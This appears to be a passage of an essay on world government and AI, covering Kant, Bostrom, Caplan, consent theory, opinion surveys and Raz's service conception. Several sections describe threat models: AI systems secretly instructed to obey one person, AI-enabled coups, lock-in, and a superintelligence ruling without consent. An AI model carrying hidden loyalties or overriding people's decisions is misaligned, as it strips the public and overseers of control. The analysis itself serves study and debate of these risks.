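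India is probably the best evidence against Kant's claim about size. It has about 1.4 billion people, more than were alive in the world when he wrote. In 1975 its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press, and in 1977 voters removed her from office. So a very large democracy can slide toward despotism and recover. This supports Koenig-Archibugi's view in *The controversial case for a world government* that world government need not mean global tyranny. But India had foreign newspapers reporting on it and other countries where its exiles could organise, so its recovery doesn't show whether a state without either would recover too.

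Bostrom makes the most frightening case in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been harmless or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that invents it. His example is a world where people can make nuclear weapons at home from ordinary materials. If all 8 billion people could do this and only one in a billion wanted to each year, we should expect about eight attempts a year.

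In Bostrom's account, states by default have only a limited ability to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has only a limited ability to solve its collective problems, and people have very varied motives. If the urn of possible inventions holds a black ball, a technology that would destroy civilisation under these conditions, civilisation can survive only by policing nearly everyone, governing globally, or both. Bostrom offers this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that the same powers could help a despot. If he is right, though, keeping states separate, as Kant preferred, would be fatal once someone invented such a technology.

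### Mutual restraint without a ruler

Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that there is an alternative to both anarchy and rule by a master. People can be killed by their neighbours when nobody is in charge, or by whoever is in charge, and he thinks a good order protects them from both. In such an order, which he calls "negarchy", the members bind one another so that none can attack the others and no central authority can dominate them.

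His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on each other, but they kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. He wants nuclear-armed states to restrain one another in a similar way, through arms control deep enough that nobody can use the weapons quickly. The obvious weakness of the example is that the arrangement ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, though it had held for over seventy years in a country that tripled in area.

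Applied to AI, the idea might mean splitting the key that licenses large training runs on advanced chips. Seven governments would each hold one part, and it would take any five parts to sign a license. No government could license its own secret project alone, and any three could block a project they considered dangerous. The seven together would still be a world authority over these training runs, but it would have no single head.

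Splitting the key helps a great deal if the governments fail independently. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of falling to a would-be despot within a generation. That would be the chance of a despot getting the whole key if one government held it, whereas the chance that at least five of the seven fall is about 0.02 per cent. But suppose all seven guard their parts with an AI system from the same company, and somebody at the company has secretly instructed it to obey him. He can then get all seven parts through that one system, so splitting the key adds almost no protection against him.

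Deudney's middle way also needs its members to remain roughly equal, because a member that could make its own chips would no longer need the other six.

### Which of Kant's premises AI would change

Around AD 110, Pliny the Younger was governing a Roman province in what is now Turkey when fire destroyed much of the city of Nicomedia. He wrote to the emperor Trajan to ask whether he could form a fire brigade of 150 men. The letter and the reply each took weeks to arrive. Trajan refused because such clubs tended to turn political.

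A machine administration would have answered Pliny in a second. It could also read every farmer's complaint about the grain tax and apply the same law in every province. Kleingeld mentions that some of Kant's critics had already appealed to technology to dismiss his worry about size, but they wrote before 1994, when a computer couldn't do a governor's job. With advanced AI, the claim that law weakens with distance may stop being true.

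But better technology would also have delivered Trajan's refusal faster. Fang argues that technology may solve the problem of governing at a distance without making people care about decisions made far away, and that rulers have more motive and resources to use new tools than private citizens do. AI could narrow that gap if everyone had an assistant that explained how a new regulation would affect their street, though whether it did would depend on who controlled the assistant.

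AI might also remove a little-noticed check on despots, which is their need to give officials public rules. Kant thought that a monarchy could reform itself more easily than a democracy without separated powers. As Fang explains it, a monarch can't do everything himself, so he needs officials and has to give them public rules. Those rules then take on a certainty of their own, even if they began as one man's wishes. An AI workforce that understood the ruler's wishes perfectly could carry them out case by case without any published rules. But AI could equally be designed to apply only published laws made by somebody other than the ruler, which would make it an unusually faithful republican official in Kant's sense.

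Several of the changes also count against separate states. Kant expected republics to be peaceful because the citizens who vote for a war have to fight it and pay for it, whereas a despot can start one "as on a pleasure party" without giving up his dinners or hunting. Citizens whose robots do the fighting are closer to the despot's position. If machines produce nearly all the wealth, a ruler surrounded by rivals also no longer needs free merchants to keep up with them. The danger of war would then stop moderating despotism, and a divided world would bring less freedom than Kant supposed.

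### How a despotism could become permanent

The most important premise in Kant's warning is that despotism eventually collapses. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that totalitarian regimes have rarely lost power to a popular uprising. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors no longer believed in the system as it stood. To last, a regime would therefore need to avoid defeat by foreign armies and keep its leaders from losing faith in the system.

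World government would remove foreign armies and the richer, freer countries whose example makes a despotism's subjects and leaders doubt it. Caplan thought new technology could deal with the other threats to such a regime. Better surveillance would find dissenters, screening for personality traits could keep doubters out of the leadership, and longer lives would delay succession.

He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He says these are guesses, but they imply that he gave a single world state at most about a 20 per cent chance of ever arising, since 25 per cent of anything larger would exceed his total of 5 per cent. They also imply that lasting totalitarian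 world government is 250 times as likely if the world unites as it is if the number of countries doesn't fall.

Caplan wrote before modern AI, which could make the screening of leaders he described unnecessary. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how an institution could store its goals digitally, with many copies and error correction, and have AI systems carry them out indefinitely. These systems don't age, and their goals need not change. The same stability could preserve a free constitution, so it increases the importance of how a world state is founded more than it favours despots.

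Recent work also suggests that a despot might not need to begin with a world government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways a small group could seize a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is very good at strategy, weapons design and hacking. In the past, plotters needed the cooperation of many people who could refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops wouldn't storm the parliament building.

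Proposed remedies for AI-enabled coups include AI that refuses to help with them, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems. A world state would need these more than any country does, since no foreign power could help its people after a coup. But a world of separate states needs them too. If one government or company gained a decisive strategic advantage and then fell to a coup, the plotters could go on to rule everyone even though no world state had been built.

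### Weighing despotism against war

Comparing the two dangers requires probabilities that nobody knows, so the ones here are assumptions. Suppose a world state has a 1 per cent chance per decade of becoming an irreversible despotism, and separate states have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of a catastrophic war. If the chance of disaster is a constant *p* per period, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of despotism is then about 63 per cent over a thousand years, and the chance of war is about 39 per cent over a century.

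The world state looks worse in that comparison only because it has ten times as long to go wrong. The table uses the same periods for both.

| Assumption | Over a century | Over a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| World state: 1% chance per decade of irreversible despotism | 10% | 63% |
| Separate states: 0.5% chance per year of catastrophic war | 39% | 99% |
| Separate states: only the tenth of those wars that allow no recovery | 5% | 39% |
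| World state: irreversible despotism at the rate implied by Caplan's 25% | 3% | 25% |

War is far more likely than despotism over either period, so if each happens only once and is equally bad, the world state is the better choice. But most catastrophic wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, while the despotism in this example never ends. If one war in ten allows no recovery, the chance of a permanent disaster over a thousand years is 39 per cent with separate states and 63 per cent with a world state, which makes separate states the better choice. Caplan's 25 per cent, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.3 per cent per decade, and at that rate the world state is again the better choice.

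The percentages also leave out the time recovery takes. On the first two assumptions, humanity would expect to spend about 370 of the next thousand years under the despotism. If people always recover from a war, and take 50 years on average, they would expect to lose about 190 years to wars and rebuilding. The two losses would be equal if recovery took about 135 years on average. But if despotisms also end, after a century on average, the expected loss under a world state falls to about 80 years. So if Kant's claim that despotism collapses still held, a world state would be much safer to try.

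The example also treats each danger as if it belonged to only one kind of world. Rawls expects civil wars inside a world state, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought they could be incessant. Separate states could end in a permanent despotism if one of them won the race to superintelligence. If the chance of that is 0.5 per cent per decade, the separate states' chance of a permanent disaster over a thousand years rises from 39 to 63 per cent. This is the same as the world state's chance, so it roughly cancels the advantage that separate states had in the third row.

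There is some historical evidence about the war figure. If the chance of a catastrophic war were 0.5 per cent each year, the world would have had about a two-in-three chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one, so the record fits the assumption. But it would also fit a chance of 0.1 per cent, and it comes from a period in which no state had superintelligence. There is no historical evidence about the despotism figure, because there has never been a world state.

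There is also little reason to expect either chance to stay constant. A world state might be in most danger while its founders still controlled the only armies. If it ran a 10 per cent risk in its first decade and none afterwards, the total risk over a thousand years would be 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent. Fang's argument suggests instead that the danger would grow as citizens lost interest. A writer who puts a world state in a scenario can choose between these possibilities by saying who could still resist it in its hundredth year.

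## Asking whether the governed have consented

A world state could avoid despotism for centuries and still rule people who never agreed to it. Many people think a ruler has no right to rule without that agreement. Agreement is easy to define in a tennis club, where every member has signed a form, but much harder to define in a country.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under a government's power without consenting to it. People who consent expressly, by saying so or swearing an oath, become permanent members of the society. Immigrants swear an oath when they become American citizens, but most people born in the United States probably never have. People consent tacitly by using the country, whether they own land there, rent a room for a week or just travel on the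 highway. Tacit consent lasts only as long as the use does, so someone who has given no other kind may give up their land, leave, and join another society or start a new one on empty land.

Locke needed tacit consent because so few people had consented expressly. David Hume thought tacit consent was worth very little. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he asks whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is really free to leave his country. Saying that the peasant consents by staying, Hume argues, is like saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

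The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), agrees with Locke that consent could create a duty to obey, and that silence can sometimes be consent. If a chairman moves the next board meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed to Tuesday. But their silence counts as consent only because they knew he was asking, had time to answer, could object easily and wouldn't suffer badly for it. Governments don't usually tell residents that staying past a certain date will count as agreement, and a resident who objects by leaving may lose her home, her job and her friends. Voting doesn't solve the problem, since people who don't vote have to obey the winner too.

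Simmons concludes that hardly any existing state has the consent of most of its people, and so hardly any has the right to rule them. He doesn't think this frees everyone to ignore the law, because murder is wrong whatever the law says, and people may have good reasons to support a state that does useful things.

### A government that nobody can leave

A world government seems to have a weaker claim to its subjects' consent than any of these states. Locke's tacit consent depends on being able to leave. Hume's peasant lacked the money and the foreign language he needed to leave his country, but he could at least have acquired them. Under a government of the whole Earth, he would have no other country to move to even if he had both.

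But most people can't make much use of the freedom to leave now. About 300 million people, less than 4 per cent of humanity, live outside the country where they were born, and many of them were fleeing a war. An emigrant also needs another state to let her in. Locke's empty land has more or less run out, so she can only exchange one government for another. Being able to choose among 193 states doesn't mean she has consented to live under a state at all.

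A world government would therefore leave people no less choice than they have now about whether to live under a government at all. It would take away the choice of which government, which some people have and value. This loss would be smallest under a narrow world authority. If an inspectorate controlled only data centres, for example, a Dane who disliked Danish taxes could still move to Portugal.

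A new world authority could improve on most existing states, which are older than their citizens, by asking every adult for consent before it began. With good translation software and nearly universal phone ownership, this might not be very difficult. If 99 per cent of the world's adults said yes, the authority would have a far better claim to consent than any government in history, but about 57 million people, roughly the population of Italy, would have refused. About 130 million people are born each year, so it would also need to ask the 2.6 billion born in its first twenty years as they grew up.

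The authority would also have to respect a refusal in some way. If people who refuse must obey just as if they had consented, asking them is a formality, and by Simmons's standard their consent wouldn't count for much either.

### Whether a ruler can consent for a people

Most scenarios don't go near 8 billion separate answers. Governments sign a treaty, and the writer treats this as the agreement of the governed.

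Buchanan and Keohane deny that the consent of states is enough to make a global institution legitimate, because many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. The government of such a state has no legitimacy to transfer when it consents. Suppose a president who seized power in a coup lets a world inspectorate enter every laboratory in his country. A chemist he imprisoned for organising a strike has not agreed to the inspections. If his signature counted as her consent, he could also consent to her imprisonment on her behalf.

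International law still treats a dictator's signature as valid, because it generally lets whoever controls a country make treaties for it. Without this rule, other governments couldn't make binding arms control agreements with dictatorships, and the dictators' neighbours would be in more danger. A dictator's promise gives other governments a reason to hold him to it, and it may keep his people safer, but neither of these means that his people have consented.

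One could instead defend state consent as protection for weak states, because strong states can't impose an institution on them if every state has to agree. Buchanan and Keohane reply that this would let tyrannies veto institutions that everybody else needs. They also think weak states, which form a majority in most international bodies, generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those bodies than inside them.

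The consent of elected governments is worth more, but they don't think it is enough. A small democracy has to join the World Trade Organization to take part effectively in the world economy, so its membership is hardly voluntary. Voters are also far removed from the eventual decision. A voter in Uruguay elects a legislator, who approves a treaty, which sets up an office, whose staff write a rule about computer chips. By then the voter's influence may be only formal.

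One proposed treaty shows how loosely state consent can be understood. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. Their agreement would ban training an AI with more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for training above 10^22. An Executive Council would govern it, with the two superpowers as its first members. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join once they understand the danger, perhaps encouraged by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. They mention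 economic sanctions for cases where that isn't enough.

Suppose Brazil signs after a year of sanctions. The treaty would probably be legally valid. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. Some governments wanted the rule to cover economic pressure too, but the conference that adopted the convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. Morally, Brazil's signature looks much like the decision of Hume's passenger to stay on board. Brazil would also be agreeing to rules that don't exist yet, because the plan limits how many parties must approve changes to the agreement so that it can respond quickly.

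Scher and colleagues argue mainly from the danger rather than from consent. They hold that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that a halt works only if it covers every country. If they are right about the danger, the sanctions may well be justified. Their coalition could then have a good reason to act without Brazil's free agreement. A scenario that includes such a coalition should make clear whether it claims that every country freely agreed or that the coalition had good reason to act without such agreement.

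### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critical analysis of Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, describes a widening gap between the power of international institutions and the justification for that power, a gap that states can't close merely by consenting and delegating. One obvious way to close it would be to make the institutions democratic, with an equal say for everyone. Buchanan and Keohane think this is out of reach for now, because there is no worldwide public that habitually discusses common problems, and a federation of today's states would include many illegitimate ones.

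So they propose what they call the Complex Standard. It keeps a place for consent. An institution is presumably illegitimate unless democratic states that respect their citizens' rights go on consenting to it, though a few may stay out. (Switzerland joined the United Nations only in 2002, and that hardly made the UN illegitimate before then.) The institution should also meet these conditions:

- It doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery.
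- It provides benefits that people couldn't otherwise get. If a feasible alternative would do significantly better without costing too much to set up, that counts against it.
- Its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, did badly here, since more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.
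- It gives outsiders the information they need to check all this, justifies its more controversial policies in public, and lets critics challenge whom it answers to and by what standards.

The last condition matters most in practice, because outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the others. Buchanan and Keohane compare judging an institution to buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic look at the engine, the buyer can assume something is wrong.

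Suppose a world inspectorate for AI made 200 surprise visits last year, all of them in poor countries, and a campaign group in Dhaka asks why. To meet the standard, the inspectorate has to publish the figures, give its reasons and let the group argue that somebody other than the richest members should supervise it. It could withhold some details that might help people build dangerous AI, since the presumption in favour of openness is "very strong but rebuttable". If it kept refusing to answer at all, the group could presume it was illegitimate.

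This is a useful test, though few scenarios include enough detail to apply it. But it may be too lenient toward a world authority. Buchanan and Keohane accept that in extraordinary circumstances an institution could fail one or two of the first three conditions and still be legitimate. This might happen if there were no feasible alternative, life without the institution would be grim enough, and it were able and willing to correct its faults. The exception is a small concession for a trade body, but it could excuse a great deal in an authority meant to prevent human extinction, because the alternative would be as grim as possible. If that authority can forbid rivals, it can also make sure there is no feasible alternative.

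Buchanan and Keohane could answer that they designed the standard for institutions that generally don't use force, and that an authority unwilling to correct itself doesn't qualify for the exception. Both points are fair, and they suggest that a world authority with soldiers, human or not, should have to meet the standard and further requirements.

The political philosopher David Lefkowitz is less demanding about consent. His *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are not democratic and did not come from an agreement made in free and fair conditions. If so, an authority may not need consent at all, and its legitimacy may depend instead on how well it governs.

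### What people would have agreed to

If people haven't consented, a writer may be tempted to say that they would have if they had understood the situation. This is called hypothetical consent, and it is an appealing idea for a world where the rulers are much cleverer than the ruled.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, explained in 1973 why hypothetical consent doesn't bind anyone. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday I find out that it is a masterpiece. You can't make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that I would have accepted on Monday. This is true even if you would have consented with better information. A bank might predict perfectly that you would take out a loan if you understood your finances, but it still can't issue the loan until you sign.

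Hypothetical consent does matter in some cases. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would presumably want to live. But she relies on a guess only because she can't ask him, and if he wakes up and refuses, his answer replaces the guess. Kant used hypothetical agreement differently, as a test for lawmakers. In "Theory and Practice" he says that a law is unjust if a whole people couldn't possibly agree to it. If they could, they should regard it as just, even if they would probably refuse when asked. The test may well rule out bad laws, but a law can pass it even if the entire population opposes it.

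The most ambitious version comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a goal for the first superintelligence. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and mistakenly asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this helps Fred by handing him box B. Yudkowsky wants the machine to do this for all of humanity, on every subject. It would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

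The machine acts on these improved wishes where they agree, and holds back where they conflict or it can't work them out. Yudkowsky wants it to require less agreement to stop something than to approve it. He proposed this to keep programmers from imposing their own values on everyone. The proposal includes every living person, and it doesn't fix today's opinions permanently. A superintelligence programmed in 1800 with the morals of that generation would have accepted slavery.

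But nobody's improved self can consent for them. Suppose a 70-year-old Mexican farmer has built her whole life around her church. The machine calculates that she and almost everyone else would stop believing after a few centuries of reading, so it arranges the world for people without religion. If she objects, then on a strict reading of the proposal, the machine could treat her objection as it treated Fred's request for box A. A better calculation wouldn't help, because she objects to not having made the decision herself.

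Defenders can reasonably reply that people who knew more and had thought longer would presumably still dislike having their lives rearranged without being asked. The machine would discover that wish and ask them. Yudkowsky also wanted it to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an approach like this would leave humanity in charge of its own future and give people less to fight over, since no group would gain by building the machine first.

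If the machine asks people, they can really consent, but the consent then comes from their answers, and the extrapolation only determines what they are asked. If the machine concludes that their wiser selves wouldn't insist on being asked, it goes ahead based on a calculation that none of them can check. A scenario could avoid this by making an actual vote a fixed requirement, whatever the machine predicted.

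Defenders can also make the more modest claim that a careful estimate of what people would want may be the best goal available, since somebody has to give a superintelligence some goal and 8 billion people can't write it together. That may be true, but it treats humanity like the unconscious patient, whose wishes others have to estimate, even though people can say what they want.

### Seventeen countries and a world government

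Social scientists have asked people directly whether they want a world government. The largest study, Ghassim and Pauli's *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), surveyed about 42,000 people online in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021. The countries, which together have more than half of the world's population, were Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples ranged from 1,017 people in Spain to 3,609 in France, with quotas to match each country's population by age, gender, region and, in most countries, education.

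Ghassim and Pauli randomly divided respondents in each country into groups and described a different world government to each. One group read only the words "world government". Another read about a democratic one, in which people worldwide would be represented through free and fair elections or take part in other ways. A third read about one with "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read both descriptions. In 2021 Ghassim and Pauli added versions that mentioned the coronavirus pandemic. Respondents answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no middle option. Because the groups were random, any large difference between them must come from the description.

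| World government described as | Support, each country counted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Focused on the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and focused on the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

Majorities in 16 of the 17 countries supported the fourth version, from 56 per cent in Russia to 82 per cent in the country with the most support. These results are strong evidence against the assumption, made by many opponents of world government and some supporters, that ordinary people would never accept one. The exception was the United States, where 55 per cent opposed the fourth version and 70 per cent opposed a world government when the question didn't describe it. This is a serious problem for any scenario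 in which the United States leads the effort to create one.

The weighted figures in the right-hand column depend mostly on 1,263 Chinese and 1,034 Indian respondents, because China and India have about two thirds of the combined population of the 17 countries. With four versions shown to groups of equal size, only about 300 people in China and 260 in India saw each one. Chinese respondents may also have been cautious about what they told a survey company, although the survey was anonymous.

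Ghassim and Pauli found that support was generally higher in countries that are more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. This fits the idea that people expect a world government to give their country more influence or give them freedoms they lack at home. Ghassim and Pauli acknowledge that seventeen countries is a small sample for separating the effects of four factors that tend to go together.

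Wording also makes a large difference, and Americans evidently accept or reject similar proposals depending on what they are called. Ghassim and Pauli note that in other recent surveys most Americans supported "global democracy", including a world parliament and a global government. WFM Canada's *International Poll*, from a group that campaigns for world federation, reports that earlier work by Ghassim found majority support for global democracy in both the United Kingdom and the United States.

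### Reforming the United Nations

A world authority might grow out of the United Nations instead. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States about what kind of UN they want. They varied nine features of the UN in a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between packages that differ in several features at once. A person might compare a UN with binding decisions and an elected chamber with one that has neither. From these choices, the researchers can work out how much each feature adds to a package's appeal.

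People mostly wanted to keep or increase the UN's authority over its members. According to Democracy Without Borders' *International survey* (2022), Ghassim's account of the 2019 survey, they liked a second chamber, preferably one that citizens elect directly. They also wanted decisions on important environmental and economic matters to bind every state. The least popular option in all six countries was for decisions to bind only the states that accept them.

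That option is the purest form of consent by states, so these respondents would rather governments couldn't choose which decisions bind them. But people in China, Russia and the United States, which have vetoes in the Security Council, on average wanted to keep them. It is easy to support binding decisions if your own government can block them. People in the three surveyed countries without a veto were significantly less keen on the existing vetoes.

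### What a survey answer amounts to

Survey answers may be insincere, but there is some evidence against this for a related proposal, a global climate scheme that would cost rich countries money. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) describes a list experiment on the scheme that Fabre and colleagues ran in the United States and four Western European countries. In a list experiment, researchers show some people a short list of policies and others the same list with one sensitive policy added, and ask only how many they support. The difference between the two groups' averages shows how popular the sensitive policy is, without anyone having to reveal their opinion of it. Fabre and colleagues found no sign that people were claiming to support the climate scheme just to look good.

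Even if everyone in Ghassim and Pauli's survey answered sincerely, they haven't consented to a world government, because nobody asked them to. Someone who ticks "somewhat support" for a small payment hasn't promised to obey anything, and since the answers are anonymous, nobody could hold her to it. The democratic government focused on global issues had the support of 69 per cent of respondents, but about 28 per cent of all respondents supported it only "somewhat". Respondents learned nothing about its police, its taxes or what it would do to their country if their country lost a vote. The 42,000 respondents are also only about one in every 100,000 people in the 17 countries, and the rest can't have consented through a survey they never saw.

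Surveys are better at showing that consent is missing than that it exists. When 70 per cent of Americans oppose a proposal, a writer can't plausibly claim that Americans agreed to it. Founders of a world government can also use surveys to learn what people would want changed before a real vote. In this case, people mostly want the government to be democratic and to stay within its remit.

These surveys measure something closer to perceived legitimacy, and people may form those perceptions without knowing much about how an institution works. Ghassim also asked about existing global governance. In *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, he reports that most people across the 17 countries don't see it as highly undemocratic, although scholars often call it undemocratic.

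### Who could give "strong public buy-in"

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably (Future of Life Institute, 2025). *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that the statement has more than 133,000 signatories, and that prominent researchers consider it an impermissible imposition to build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

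Hardin (2026) says in the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that superintelligence "sorely lacks" this buy-in, and cites a new poll. According to a comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 5 per cent of respondents supported the current fast, unregulated development of advanced AI, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI yet. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* reports that the respondents were Americans and that the poll was the institute's own. The institute wants a ban, so it isn't a neutral pollster, but 5 per cent is so low that a large majority would probably still have opposed the present course if the question had been somewhat different.

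Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity, and a superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger everyone else as well. So "public" should mean everyone in the world, but they have no way to give or refuse consent together. The US Congress could approve a project on behalf of Americans. The UN General Assembly could vote, but many of its members represent unelected governments. The signatories deliberately chose to sign, unlike people answering a poll, but they are about one person in 61,000 and can speak only for themselves.

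Another possibility is a citizens' assembly like the Global Assembly of 2021, in which 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world met online to discuss climate change. A similar assembly could spend months questioning the engineers, and its verdict would be better evidence of what informed people think than a quick poll would be. However, choosing 100 people by lottery doesn't give them the right to accept a risk of death for everyone else.

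That leaves a worldwide vote, and somebody would have to choose the threshold. If 80 per cent of adults voted to go ahead, more than a billion people who had voted no would still face the danger. Locke allowed a majority to decide for everyone, but only after each person had agreed to join the society, and nobody has joined a world society in that sense.

"Buy-in" is vaguer than "consent", and the signatories may have chosen it to avoid these problems. It works well as a reason to wait, because it puts the burden on the people who want to build superintelligence, and nobody can treat public silence as permission. But the signatories ask for public support only before the ban ends, not before it starts. A worldwide ban would need an authority to enforce it, including against people who want superintelligence because they are dying of something it might cure. There is a sensible case for requiring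 public support only to end the ban, since a later generation can lift a ban but can't undo an extinction, though someone who is dying could understand that case and still not consent to the ban.

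## Asking whether good rule by a superintelligence can replace consent

Asking everyone for consent takes time, and people die in the meantime. About 4.8 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2023, most of them from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. If a superintelligence could have saved nearly all of them by taking over the world's health ministries that January, it would be hard to tell their parents that it should have held a referendum first.

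That is the best reason to want a wise and benevolent machine as ruler. Human rulers also get tired, favour their relatives and have to please whoever keeps them in office. A machine needn't do any of this, and it could care as much about a child in Chad as about one in Canada. Accepting its rule wouldn't mean giving up much consent, because if Simmons is right, most people haven't consented to their present governments. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by those who know best partly because no group of people had ever shown the necessary knowledge, but as Rost points out, a superintelligence might have it.

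The case assumes that engineers have solved alignment, so that the superintelligence pursues what is good for people, perhaps by acting on their extrapolated wishes, as Yudkowsky proposed. The main philosophical objections apply even if this assumption is true.

### How an order can bind someone who never agreed to it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate if it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, divides it into three conditions:

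1. A person acts better on her own reasons by following the authority's orders than by not following them (normal justification).
2. The authority bases its orders on those reasons (dependence).
3. Getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for herself (independence).

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member may have no opinion about inflatable toys, but she wants the marina to run well, and the board is better placed to see to that. If the rule is binding, she shouldn't weigh it against her own reasons for bringing an inflatable slide, because it replaces them. The rule then gives her what Raz calls an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

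A superintelligence could take the board's place. Awa captains a fishing boat in Senegal, and she wants fish to sell this week and fish to catch in ten years. She can't count the fish, so on her own she would stop fishing in the right week in about four seasons out of ten. The machine tracks every shoal off West Africa and gets the week right in nine. This year it orders all boats to stop on 3 May. The order meets the first condition because Awa does better by obeying than by guessing. It meets the second if the machine chose the date for the sake of the fish and the people who live off them. She presumably doesn't care about choosing the date herself, so the order meets the third. On Raz's account it then binds her, although she never voted for the machine. If the sea looks full of fish on 4 May, she should still stay in port, because the machine has already taken those fish into account.

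Kirby explains that for Raz, consent can only tip the balance when an authority falls just short of the conditions for legitimacy. So a follower of Raz wouldn't say that good rule replaces consent, because consent was never the basis of rulers' legitimacy.

Raz's account gives human governments authority over some people on some subjects, but not others. He thought an expert pharmacologist, for example, might not have to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. But a superintelligence would know more than the pharmacologist too, so its authority could extend to almost everyone on almost every subject. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that Raz's first condition can't rule out the legitimacy of a rational, expert dictator. It finds this objection stronger than the charge that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may order.

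### What people should decide for themselves

One of those limits is the independence condition. As Kirby explains it, people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects, commitments and relationships. An order to marry Ibrahima wouldn't bind Awa, even if the machine correctly predicted that she would be happier with him than with Moussa, because part of the value of a marriage comes from having chosen it. The same goes for her religion and her friends. The machine may therefore govern fisheries, air traffic and epidemics, but not these personal choices.

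Many political questions fall somewhere between the fish and wedding cases. If a fire destroyed a town centre, the machine's plan for rebuilding it might be cheaper and safer than anything the residents could draw up. They might still want to decide where the market goes, because that is part of what makes it their town. Raz's condition concerns individuals, so it isn't obvious that it applies to towns or nations. If it does, it would leave many ordinary political decisions to them, such as what schools teach and how much to spend on opera.

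The condition is also hard to apply. If the residents' plan brings a slightly higher risk of another fire, they have to weigh that risk against the value of deciding for themselves. Placani doubts that people can always do this, because the two values may have no common scale. Somebody then has to decide which matters the machine should decide. If the machine does, it sets the limits of its own authority. The handover to AIs in *AI 2040: Plan A* has the same problem.

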